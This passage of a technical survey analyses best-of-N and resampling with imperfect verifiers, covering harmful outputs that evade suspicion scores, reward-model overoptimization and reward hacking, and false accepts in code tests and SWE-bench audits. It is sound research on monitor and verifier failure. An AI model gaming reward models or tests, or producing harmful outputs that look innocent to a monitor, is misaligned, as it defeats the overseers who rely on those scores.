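The last factor is one divided by the slope of the ROC curve at its origin, as verifier researchers plot it. Resampling approaches the same limit as its threshold tightens, so the two methods have the same ceiling. If some good outputs score higher than every bad one, the ceiling is 100%. Many scores come in steps, such as a judge's marks from 1 to 10. Iyengar shows that accuracy then converges to the share of outputs on the top step that are good. With a yes-or-no verdict, the top step is "accepted", which gives the ceiling from the previous section.

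The two methods reach that ceiling at different speeds. Dorner and colleagues prove that resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, provided that the ROC curve is concave. For example, when harm is rare and the bell-curve score has a separation of three standard deviations, resampling with an average of two draws cuts harm 370-fold, while best-of-2 cuts it 29-fold. With ten draws, the reductions are about 10,000-fold and 2,500-fold. Resampling stops as soon as an output looks fine, whereas best-of-N draws the same number of outputs for every prompt. However, best-of-N has predictable compute use and can draw all its outputs in parallel.

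Concavity also guarantees that accuracy never falls as *N* grows. The integral and the two-draw formula hold for a curve of any shape, and the limit requires only that the curve be smooth near its origin. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, the measured accuracies closely matched the predictions.

### Three ways the tail can look

Take the model that produces 100 harmful outputs per million, and suppose that a program draws *N* outputs for each request and delivers the least suspicious. The suspicion scores of good outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Consider three assumptions about the harmful ones:

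- *Equal spread*: their scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.
- *Lookalikes*: the same, except that 1% of harmful outputs score exactly like good ones.
- *Wide spread*: their scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

The table gives the number of harmful outputs per million delivered.

| *N* | Equal spread | Lookalikes | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 18 |
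| 5 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 1.0 | 350 |

When harm is this rare, almost every winner is a good output, so each entry can be calculated in two steps. First, find how many times more likely a harmful output is than a good one to score *x*, and average this over the winning scores *x*. Then multiply that average by the base rate.

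With equal spread, this ratio is e^(3*x* − 4.5), which shrinks toward zero as *x* falls. More draws therefore keep reducing harm, but with diminishing returns. Going from 10 draws to 100 cuts it another 34-fold, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it only about 7-fold.

If a hundredth of harmful outputs are lookalikes, whose scores are distributed exactly like those of good outputs, the ratio can't drop below 1/100. This limit is the reciprocal of the ROC curve's slope at its origin, which is 100. Ten draws capture nearly all of the hundredfold gain, so computation spent on more draws is almost entirely wasted.

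With wide spread, the ratio falls to a minimum of 0.11 at a score of −1 and rises again below that, so an output scoring far below −1 is more likely to be harmful than one scoring near −1, even though it looks more innocent. Best-of-N reduces harm most with five draws, by a factor of 7. By 1,000 draws, it leads to slightly more harm than delivering the first output unchecked, and with billions of draws most selected outputs would be harmful. Resampling also loses its guaranteed advantage, because the ROC curve isn't concave here. With ten draws on average, it reduces harm 6.2-fold, slightly less than the 6.4-fold reduction from best-of-10.

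A developer can't tell these situations apart by trying small values of *N*. Dorner and colleagues prove this for any score whose accuracy levels off below 100%. They show that, whatever values of *N* the developer has tested, a second score would have given almost the same results but eventually reach 100% accuracy, and a third would have done so but eventually fall to zero. If the accuracy curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't fall, but it could still do anything from staying level to rising to 100%. Gui and colleagues show that if two scores rank outputs equally well except in the top fraction δ, their accuracies at *N* differ by at most *N*δ. A defect confined to the top 0.01% of scores can therefore change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points at *N* = 10, but can largely determine accuracy at *N* = 10,000 and beyond.

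In the table, equal spread and lookalikes differ by about one harmful output per million at *N* = 2. Detecting that difference would take tens of millions of labeled outputs. Unlabeled scores wouldn't help, because 9,999 of every 10,000 come from good outputs and the overall distributions are nearly identical.

### Overoptimization of reward models

The score often comes from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Both the score and the true quality of an answer are matters of degree. The worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking when true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

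Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold model's scores for those answers.

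They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the winners and the original model's outputs. For best-of-N it has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is the average of the logarithm of the density *N*·*u*^(*N*−1) over the winners. It grows slowly, from 5.9 at *N* = 1,000 to 10 at *N* = 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed the curve

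$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to *N* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held.

The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *N*, the gain declines very slowly as *N* increases. If quality peaks at *N* = 100, then under the formula the gain disappears only at about five million draws. Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gains declined later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

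Gao and colleagues separate two causes. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, so part of the selection goes toward lucky noise. If both follow bell curves, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The winner's true quality always falls short of its score, but it still rises with every increase in *N*. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately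 manipulate the score.

They found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ \mathrm{KL}\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons. The KL divergence should therefore grow with log *M*, which for best-of-N means raising *N* roughly in proportion to the data. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and *N* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and log *M* itself explained 99.0%, so those data barely distinguish the two. Both fit far better than growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. More data helps, then, but slowly.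 Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%.

### When quality falls and when it levels off

Gui and colleagues explain the different outcomes with a calibration curve *C*(*u*), the average true quality of outputs whose score beats a share *u* of all outputs. The expected quality of the winner is a weighted average of this curve:

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 C(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

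They prove that *V* has no more turning points than *C*. If outputs with higher scores are always at least as good on average, drawing more outputs never makes the selected one worse on average. For right-or-wrong answers, this condition is equivalent to a concave ROC curve. Overoptimization occurs only if the calibration curve turns downward near the top, and where it turns determines the *N* at which the decline appears. For example, a turn in the top thousandth of scores matters once *N* is in the thousands.

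As *N* grows, true quality is guaranteed to have a single peak only if the calibration curve has at most one peak. This corrects a claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) that true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward. If outputs in the top tenth of scores were good, those in the top thousandth bad, and those in the top hundred-thousandth good again, quality would rise, fall and rise once more.

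Gui and colleagues study scores that equal true quality plus error, where quality is bounded. In this setting, whether the calibration curve turns down depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

| Errors in the score | True quality as *N* grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, equally wide for all outputs | Keeps rising toward the best possible |
| Laplace distribution, with exponential tails | Levels off above the average |
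| Heavy tails, such as the Student-*t* or Pareto distribution | Returns to the level of random choice |
| Bell curve, widest for bad outputs | Can end below random choice |

An extreme score can come from high quality or from a large error, and how likely each is depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors follow a bell curve, large ones become rare so fast that even a slightly better output is far more likely to get an extreme score. With Laplace errors, there is a limit to how much a score can raise the odds that an answer is right. If right answers have quality 1, wrong ones have quality 0 and the error has a scale of 0.5, an extreme score multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer then levels off at 65% as N grows. With heavy-tailed errors, a bad output is about as likely as a good one to get an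 extreme score, so the top score eventually stops being evidence of quality.

The last row of the table corresponds to the wide-spread safety case. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give the exact conditions for bell-curve scores. Two draws beat one if correct answers have the higher mean score. Accuracy nevertheless falls to zero in the end if wrong answers have the larger spread. If both hold, accuracy rises and then falls, with a turnover on the scale of a number *N*⋆ whose logarithm is

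$$\ln N^{\star}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues present this as a rough crossover rather than the best *N*, and it is rough indeed for rare harm. For the wide-spread case it gives 90, while the best *N* is 5 and selection becomes worse than useless near 1,000.

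*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that reinforcement learning can also fail, even with a KL penalty, when the reward's error has heavy tails, because a model can then get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in true quality. If the error has light tails and is independent of quality, the best model under the penalty does gain in quality.

Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 responses per prompt on five tasks, covering 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model. Quality rarely declined at the top of the ranking, and every decline occurred in code generation. That is reassuring for small *N*, but pools of 32 responses can't show what happens at *N* = 1,000. In their simulations, quality clearly declined by *N* = 512 when errors came from a Student-*t* distribution with few degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was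 still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

Researchers usually grade reward models by how often they rank the better of two outputs higher, but this measure can miss the problem. In one simulation where scoring errors had the widest spread for bad outputs, the score ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time, yet best-of-N performance still declined.

### Remedies

The cheapest remedy is a smaller *N*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show what it can achieve when a developer knows only the reward model's mean squared error ε² on ordinary outputs. They bound the loss compared with an ideal way of choosing by two terms, one proportional to 1/*N* and the other to

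$$\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The 1/*N* term reflects the chance of missing good outputs. The other term arises because best-of-N can make an output up to *N* times as likely as before, which magnifies errors on rare outputs. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, errors on the selected outputs could span most of that scale by *N* = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that some problems are this bad. But the bound describes the worst case, and if a reward model with the same ε has bell-curve errors, the quality of the selected outputs might never decline as *N* grows.

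They argue that best-of-N goes wrong because one number controls both computation and strictness. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It returns an output *y* with probability proportional to

$$g_0(y)\times\max\{0,\ (\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$$

where *g*₀ is the original model, *r̂* is the reward model's score, β sets the caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method never returns outputs scoring below λ. Above λ, an output's chances grow in proportion to its score instead of the top one taking everything. More draws then bring the result closer to this fixed distribution without making it stricter. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss stays under a fixed bound for any large *N*, and that with the right β no method can do substantially better in their setting. However, the right β depends on the reward model's error, which the developer may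 not know.

Ordinary resampling with a fixed threshold separates the two as well. In the wide-spread case, accepting any output with a suspicion score below −0.4 cuts harm 7.7-fold with 2.9 draws on average. That is a larger reduction than best-of-N achieves at any *N*, and allowing more attempts doesn't undo it. A developer who knew the whole calibration curve could do a little better by ranking outputs by how close their scores are to −1, the safest value. Harm would then fall up to 9-fold, and raising *N* would never increase it. Finding the safest value takes labeled examples of harmful outputs that look innocent, which are the hardest to collect.

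Khalaf and colleagues use soft best-of-N, which draws *N* outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every output has the same chance, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses outputs with known true quality to find the best λ or *N*. In one test, they corrupted the score only for the top 5% of responses, so that a higher score meant lower quality within that group. From about *N* = 50, tuned soft selection achieved 10% more true reward than best-of-N. In a more realistic test, they trained very small reward models on preferences with 25% label noise. Tuning reached the peak quality without the later decline. Where a higher score meant lower true quality throughout, the best setting was no selection.

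Results from robotics are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests selecting among candidate robot actions by scores for safety and task success. As *N* grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose scores were too high. Soft selection at *N* = 75 helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error.

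Other methods try to detect the danger and adapt:

- *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates for each prompt how heavy the tail of the scores is. It selects boldly when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy.
- Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores of a batch, treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stop drawing when the formula for *N*⋆ predicts trouble.
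- Gui and colleagues use labeled outputs to check whether the highest-scoring responses are worse than average. If they are, the developer caps *N* at a value chosen on half of the data and tests the cap on the other half. The check predicted where a cap would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

*Best-of-Tails* and Yano and colleagues' rule need no labels, which is convenient for mathematics problems but a serious weakness when harms are rare. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, 99% of batches of 100 contain no harmful output, so there is nothing for the second bell curve to fit. The tail of the scores also comes almost entirely from good outputs, so it looks the same with or without lookalikes. Gui and colleagues' check measures the right quantity, but it would need enough labeled outputs to find harmful ones among those that look most innocent.

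Best-of-N also never refuses, so if every answer to a request is harmful, it delivers the least suspicious one. A developer can add a threshold and refuse when the winner fails it. But the winner passes whenever any of the *N* outputs would, so on such requests best-of-N with a threshold delivers harm exactly as often as resampling with *N* attempts.

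## Evidence from code: unit tests and patch verifiers

Unit tests are the easiest verifiers to study, because researchers can check them by writing more tests. A program that passes a benchmark's original tests but fails a longer set is a false accept, and counting such programs gives an estimate of *m*. The estimate is usually too low because the longer set also misses some errors.

### Original tests against extended tests

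Most later work builds on an experiment by Stroebl and colleagues. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks, with the original tests as the verifier. To determine whether programs were actually correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the same tasks. They sampled 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task from most models, but 1,000 per HumanEval task from Command Light, a weak model that rarely passed. They removed tasks with evident faults in the tests, which left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

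The accuracy of accepted programs, which limits how accurate resampling can be, rose almost linearly with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. For some weak models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match it with any number of attempts. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed were wrong.

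Many of the mistakes were mundane. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also converted them to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program was correct but so slow that it timed out on larger inputs. Programs that wrongly passed also tended to be worse in other ways. For example, they followed instructions about variable names and comments less well.

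The earlier optimum of at most five attempts assumed a penalty of four times the reward. At ten times the reward, the optimum in Stroebl and colleagues' two-difficulty model is zero for almost every generator they studied. The wrong share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, for which many more attempts were worthwhile at low penalties. They found no intuitive reason for the difference.

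These models and benchmarks are old. HumanEval dates from 2021, and GPT-4o is several generations behind current frontier models. Later work confirms the mechanism on harder problems and with newer models, but developers can't assume the same cutoffs apply, because whether a cheap model can match an expensive one by resampling depends on both models and on the tests.

### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more often

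Iyengar reanalyzed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and found what looks like the opposite result, with wrong programs from better models passing more often. On HumanEval, *m* ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between *m* and single-draw accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP.

Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers use "false positive rate" differently. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which is *m*, while Stroebl and colleagues' result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. A calculation with assumed base rates shows that both results can hold. Suppose Vicuna-7B is wrong 90% of the time, GPT-4o is wrong 10% of the time, and the tests reject no correct programs.

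| Per 1,000 programs | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs (assumed) | 900 | 100 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass, *m* | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 13.5 | 31 |
| Correct programs, all of which pass | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong share of programs that pass | 12% | 3.3% |

GPT-4o writes more wrong programs that pass the tests than Vicuna-7B does, but it also writes nine times as many correct ones. The example reproduces the cutoff too, because Vicuna-7B would reach only 88% even with unlimited resampling, while GPT-4o reaches 90% on its first draw.

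*m* is about 21 times higher for GPT-4o than for Vicuna-7B, but the odds that a program is wrong before the check are 81 times lower. The lower odds outweigh the higher *m* because HumanEval is easy for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o were wrong more than about 30% of the time with the same *m*, its accepted programs would be less reliable than Vicuna-7B's. So a developer who moves to a stronger model and gives it harder work can end up with a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted.

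A likely reason *m* rises is that weak models often write programs that crash or don't do what was asked, which almost any test catches. When a strong model's program is wrong, it is more likely to fail on an edge case, which the author of a short test suite may well have overlooked.

The practical consequence is that *m* belongs to the pairing of a verifier with a generator. A developer who measured 1.5% on Vicuna-7B and then switched to GPT-4o would expect 0.17% of accepted programs to be wrong, when the true figure in this example is twenty times that. Iyengar accordingly advises measuring the error rates again whenever the generator changes. (Retuning the threshold can remove the effect for reward models, but a pass/fail test has no threshold to retune.)

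### Contest problems and weaker tests

The same ordering appears on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, each with a few public tests and a larger hidden set. Iyengar ran 80,403 different programs, which three models wrote for 140 problems, against the public tests and then against all the tests.

The errors behind this average were concentrated in a few problems, where the public tests accepted many wrong programs. On most problems they accepted none. In the running example of resampling, the model was wrong 80% of the time, *m* was 5% and *a* was 10% on every task, and the ceiling was 82%. If one task in ten had *m* = 50% and the others had *m* = 0, the average *m* would be the same but the ceiling would be 93%. All the remaining errors would be on that tenth of tasks, where only about 31% of accepted answers would be correct. Better tests for those few tasks would help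 more than a small improvement everywhere.

Most of the CodeContests problems were too hard for all three models, so the success rate kept rising slowly with computation. Under Iyengar's plan for dividing the budget, it rose from 2.9% with a budget equivalent to four samples per problem from an 8-billion-parameter model to 15.3% with a budget equivalent to 256. Stopping at the first accepted program and giving the saved attempts to unsolved problems raised the 15.3% to 16.0%.

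*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that moving attempts between problems depends on trustworthy acceptances. Bae replayed stored attempts at mathematics and programming problems, using a related model's past success on the same problems to choose which unsolved problem to try next. With a perfect verifier and an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. On CodeContests, it added 4 percentage points to a baseline of 5.5%.

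Bae then simulated verifier errors on four hard sets. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did almost no harm, but accepting 2% of wrong ones cut the gain by about 40%, and accepting 5% nearly eliminated it. A problem leaves the pool as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, so at a 5% false-positive rate, a problem that the model can't solve has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer within 16 attempts. When a model is right only 2% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong at a 2% false-positive rate, and about 70% are wrong at 5%.

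Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, varied verifier strength directly. They used 28 recent contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved at least once in 512 tries but less than 70% of the time. They compared seven verifiers. One accepted everything, three rejected roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the other three used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, or both. The combined tests also determined which programs counted as correct.

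Drawing more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong, which the ceiling formula explains. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, verifiers that accept every correct program and reject 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong ones have ceilings of 10%, 13%, 18% and 31%, respectively. Even with the strongest of these verifiers, eight draws achieve 96% of the success rate that unlimited draws would.

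A few tests were enough to reject most wrong programs. The verifier calibrated to reject 75% of them used an average of 1.5 tests per problem, while the private suites averaged 37.5. However, Yoshiyama and colleagues chose the tests for this verifier by looking at which wrong programs they caught. A short suite can therefore look effective and still leave a low ceiling on hard problems, because the remaining errors appear only on unusual inputs.

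Yoshiyama and colleagues propose improving *q* instead. For each target problem, their method trains the model on related practice problems it generates itself, without using the target's tests. This raised accuracy by 35 percentage points without a verifier, and the results barely depended on which verifier was applied afterwards. But on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, the training gave almost no benefit, and a strong verifier that could pick out a rare correct program did slightly better.

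### Judging patches for real software

Iyengar tested a patch verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the code and writes a patch, which is then graded by hidden tests. A developer using such an agent on a new issue has no hidden tests, so they need another way to judge the patch.

Iyengar's data came from an agent with 32 billion parameters and a language model judge that estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Rejecting every patch scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, which means the judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches. With one attempt, the chance of delivering a correct patch is (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). This doesn't depend on *m*, so catching more wrong patches can't raise it.

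When an agent is allowed several attempts, rejecting a wrong patch lets it try again. The following table uses the agent's solve rate of 32.5% and three assumed settings of a judge. Iyengar's figures imply the middle setting's false alarm rate, and the other error rates are invented for illustration.

| Judge's setting | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | **32.5%** | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
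| Lenient (*a* = 5%, *m* = 60%) | 31% | **40%** | 43% | 43% |
| Middle (*a* = 23%, *m* = 30%) | 25% | 39% | **50%** | 55% |
| Strict (*a* = 50%, *m* = 12%) | 16% | 29% | 45% | **66%** |

A stricter setting has a higher ceiling but approaches it more slowly, so the best setting (in bold) moves down the table as attempts increase. Iyengar's planner followed the same pattern on the real data.

The table assumes that all issues are equally difficult, and real gains are smaller. The judge was also more lenient on easy issues, so a strict threshold rejected a larger share of correct patches on difficult issues, where another correct patch was least likely. A version of the planner that ignored this chose too strict a threshold at 16 attempts. Its choices fell 2.4 percentage points short of the best on average, compared with 0.3 for one that accounted for it.

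Submitting the highest-scoring patch worked better than any of the three thresholds Iyengar tried, by 4.4 points at 16 attempts. This does not contradict Dorner and colleagues' proof that resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N, because the proof compares the methods at the same average number of draws. Iyengar compared them at the same maximum number and counted a failure whenever all 16 patches fell below the threshold.

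Counting a withheld patch as no better than a wrong one may also understate the benefit of filtering. If the judge rejects half of the wrong patches, filtering a single attempt at each of 100 issues withholds about 34 wrong patches and 7 correct ones. Filtering is then worthwhile if the harm from a wrong patch is more than about a fifth of the value of a correct one, as it surely is for security-sensitive code.

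A model can also write tests from the issue description. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that filtering patches with such tests substantially raised the share of correct patches among those that remained, but kept only 48% to 73% of the correct patches. An earlier system kept 30% to 41%. These are false alarm rates of 27% to 70%, which are far too high for a single attempt. More attempts may not fix this, because for 28% of issues, none of ten generated tests failed on the original code and passed with the correct fix. On those issues, a filter that relies on such tests cannot identify a correct patch, no matter how many patches the agent writes.

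### Audits of the tests

The hidden tests that grade these experiments are also imperfect, and several audits have looked for wrong patches among those that pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches from an early agent were wrong but passed SWE-bench's tests. In the other, an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Tests for contest problems seem to be more reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that only 4 of 216 passing repairs to LiveCodeBench programs were wrong, though it cites another study that found an error rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101.

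More thorough searches find more false accepts. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for code that the original suites left unexercised, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added further tests to catch them. The strengthened suites rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth, so false accepts had inflated some agents' scores more than others'.

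All of these audits report the share of passing patches that are wrong, which looks modest because the agents are good. The false accept rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass, is much higher. If the strengthened suites are right and the original ones rejected no correct patches, the leading agent's patches were wrong on 37.8% of issues and wrong but passing on 16.6%, so *m* is about 44%. Such a high rate for a strong agent fits the trend that Iyengar found on much simpler tasks.

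Strengthened tests can also reject correct patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that required details peculiar to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, but others may remain. Verdicts that a patch is wrong can also be disputed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training set of software tasks, using two families of language models to find wrong patches among those that passed and confirming each with a counterexample. When two of the researchers judged 15 of these patches without seeing the verdicts, one agreed that 10 were incorrect and the other that 12 were. If a quarter of Yu and colleagues' rejections of the leading agent's patches were mistaken, *m* would still be about 37%.

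The SWE-Gym audit then turned its counterexamples into 493 new tests covering 143 tasks. It kept a test only if the reference patch and every patch not labeled wrong passed it. This rule guards against new false alarms, but it also discards any test that exposes an error the auditors missed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) focuses on correct patches that fail the tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the issue didn't mention. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI's benchmark guide, *SWE-bench Verified*, had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and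 now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. Stroebl and colleagues had been unsure whether a verifier ever rejects every correct solution in practice, and these tests nearly do. Sampling another patch helps only if the agent happens to guess the name. Some of the 26 issues that none of the 175 systems in Iyengar's data solved may have the same problem.

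An agent can also pass such tests by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the issue for some tasks. The false alarm rate therefore also depends on the generator, and is lower for models that saw the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

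False accepts raise a benchmark score and false alarms lower it, so they partly cancel. They don't cancel when developers use the same tests to select patches or reward a model in training. Wrong patches that pass still limit accuracy, and tests that require a name the model wasn't given favor patches that happen to use it over equally good ones that don't.

### From passing tests to mergeable code

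A project's maintainer may also reject a patch that works correctly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge the patch. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. A patch passes only if it meets every requirement the maintainer considers essential, which can include staying within the scope of the task or following the project's conventions.

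If the standard is whether the maintainer would merge a patch, a patch that works can still be a bad output. One task asks for a single function through which the program will print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was identical, but the maintainer had required consistent use of the function because the shortcut would break if someone later changed where warnings go. If 60 of 100 patches pass the tests and the maintainer would merge only 40 of those 60, a third of the passing patches are bad by this standard, even if they all work.

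FrontierCode tries to reduce both false passes and false failures. Each task's author tries to write a wrong or lazy solution that passes and a valid but unusual one that fails, then revises the criteria to fix any errors this exposes. Before the tests run, a language model adapts them to the names and wording in the patch so that a valid patch doesn't fail over a function name. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.

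Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors compared with SWE-bench Pro, but they describe this reduction in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds. Some of the criteria also rely on a language model to judge style and design, and that model is a different kind of verifier with its own error rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the benchmark's quality as "Not enough info".

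In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set of 150.

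## Evidence from reasoning: judges, reward models and proofs

Mathematics and science questions rarely come with tests that a program can run on an answer. In experiments, researchers can grade answers against an answer key. Without a key, a program choosing among a model's answers to a new question needs another signal, such as how often each answer appears, a language model's verdict or a reward model's score.

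### From coverage to selection

Iyengar compared coverage with selection on 128 MATH problems, using thousands of stored answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the chance that at least one answer is correct, reaches 98%. The accuracy of majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, stays near 43%. Voting succeeds only if the correct answer is more common than every wrong one, and drawing more answers doesn't change which is most common.

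A verifier could pick out a rare correct answer or a rare wrong one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) reported an early sign of this when too many samples lowered the accuracy of the answers its verifier selected. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan et al., 2025) found a related weakness in newer models. It used a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to score 32 answers per problem from a reasoning model with 32 billion. The problems included AIME, an American math competition exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

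| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Highest score of 32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Most common of 32 | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

On all three mathematics benchmarks, picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than ignoring the scores and picking the most common answer. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, so one wrong solution with an extreme score can't outweigh a dozen that agree. This protection works only if answers are short enough to compare, which rules out proofs and essays, and if wrong solutions don't converge on the same answer.

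### ROC predictions on real questions

Dorner and colleagues tested their ROC theorems on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500, which contains 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Qwen3 and Llama models served as both generators and verifiers. In the main setup, the verifier reasoned about an answer, rated it from 0 to 10, and repeated this five times. The average rating was the answer's final score.

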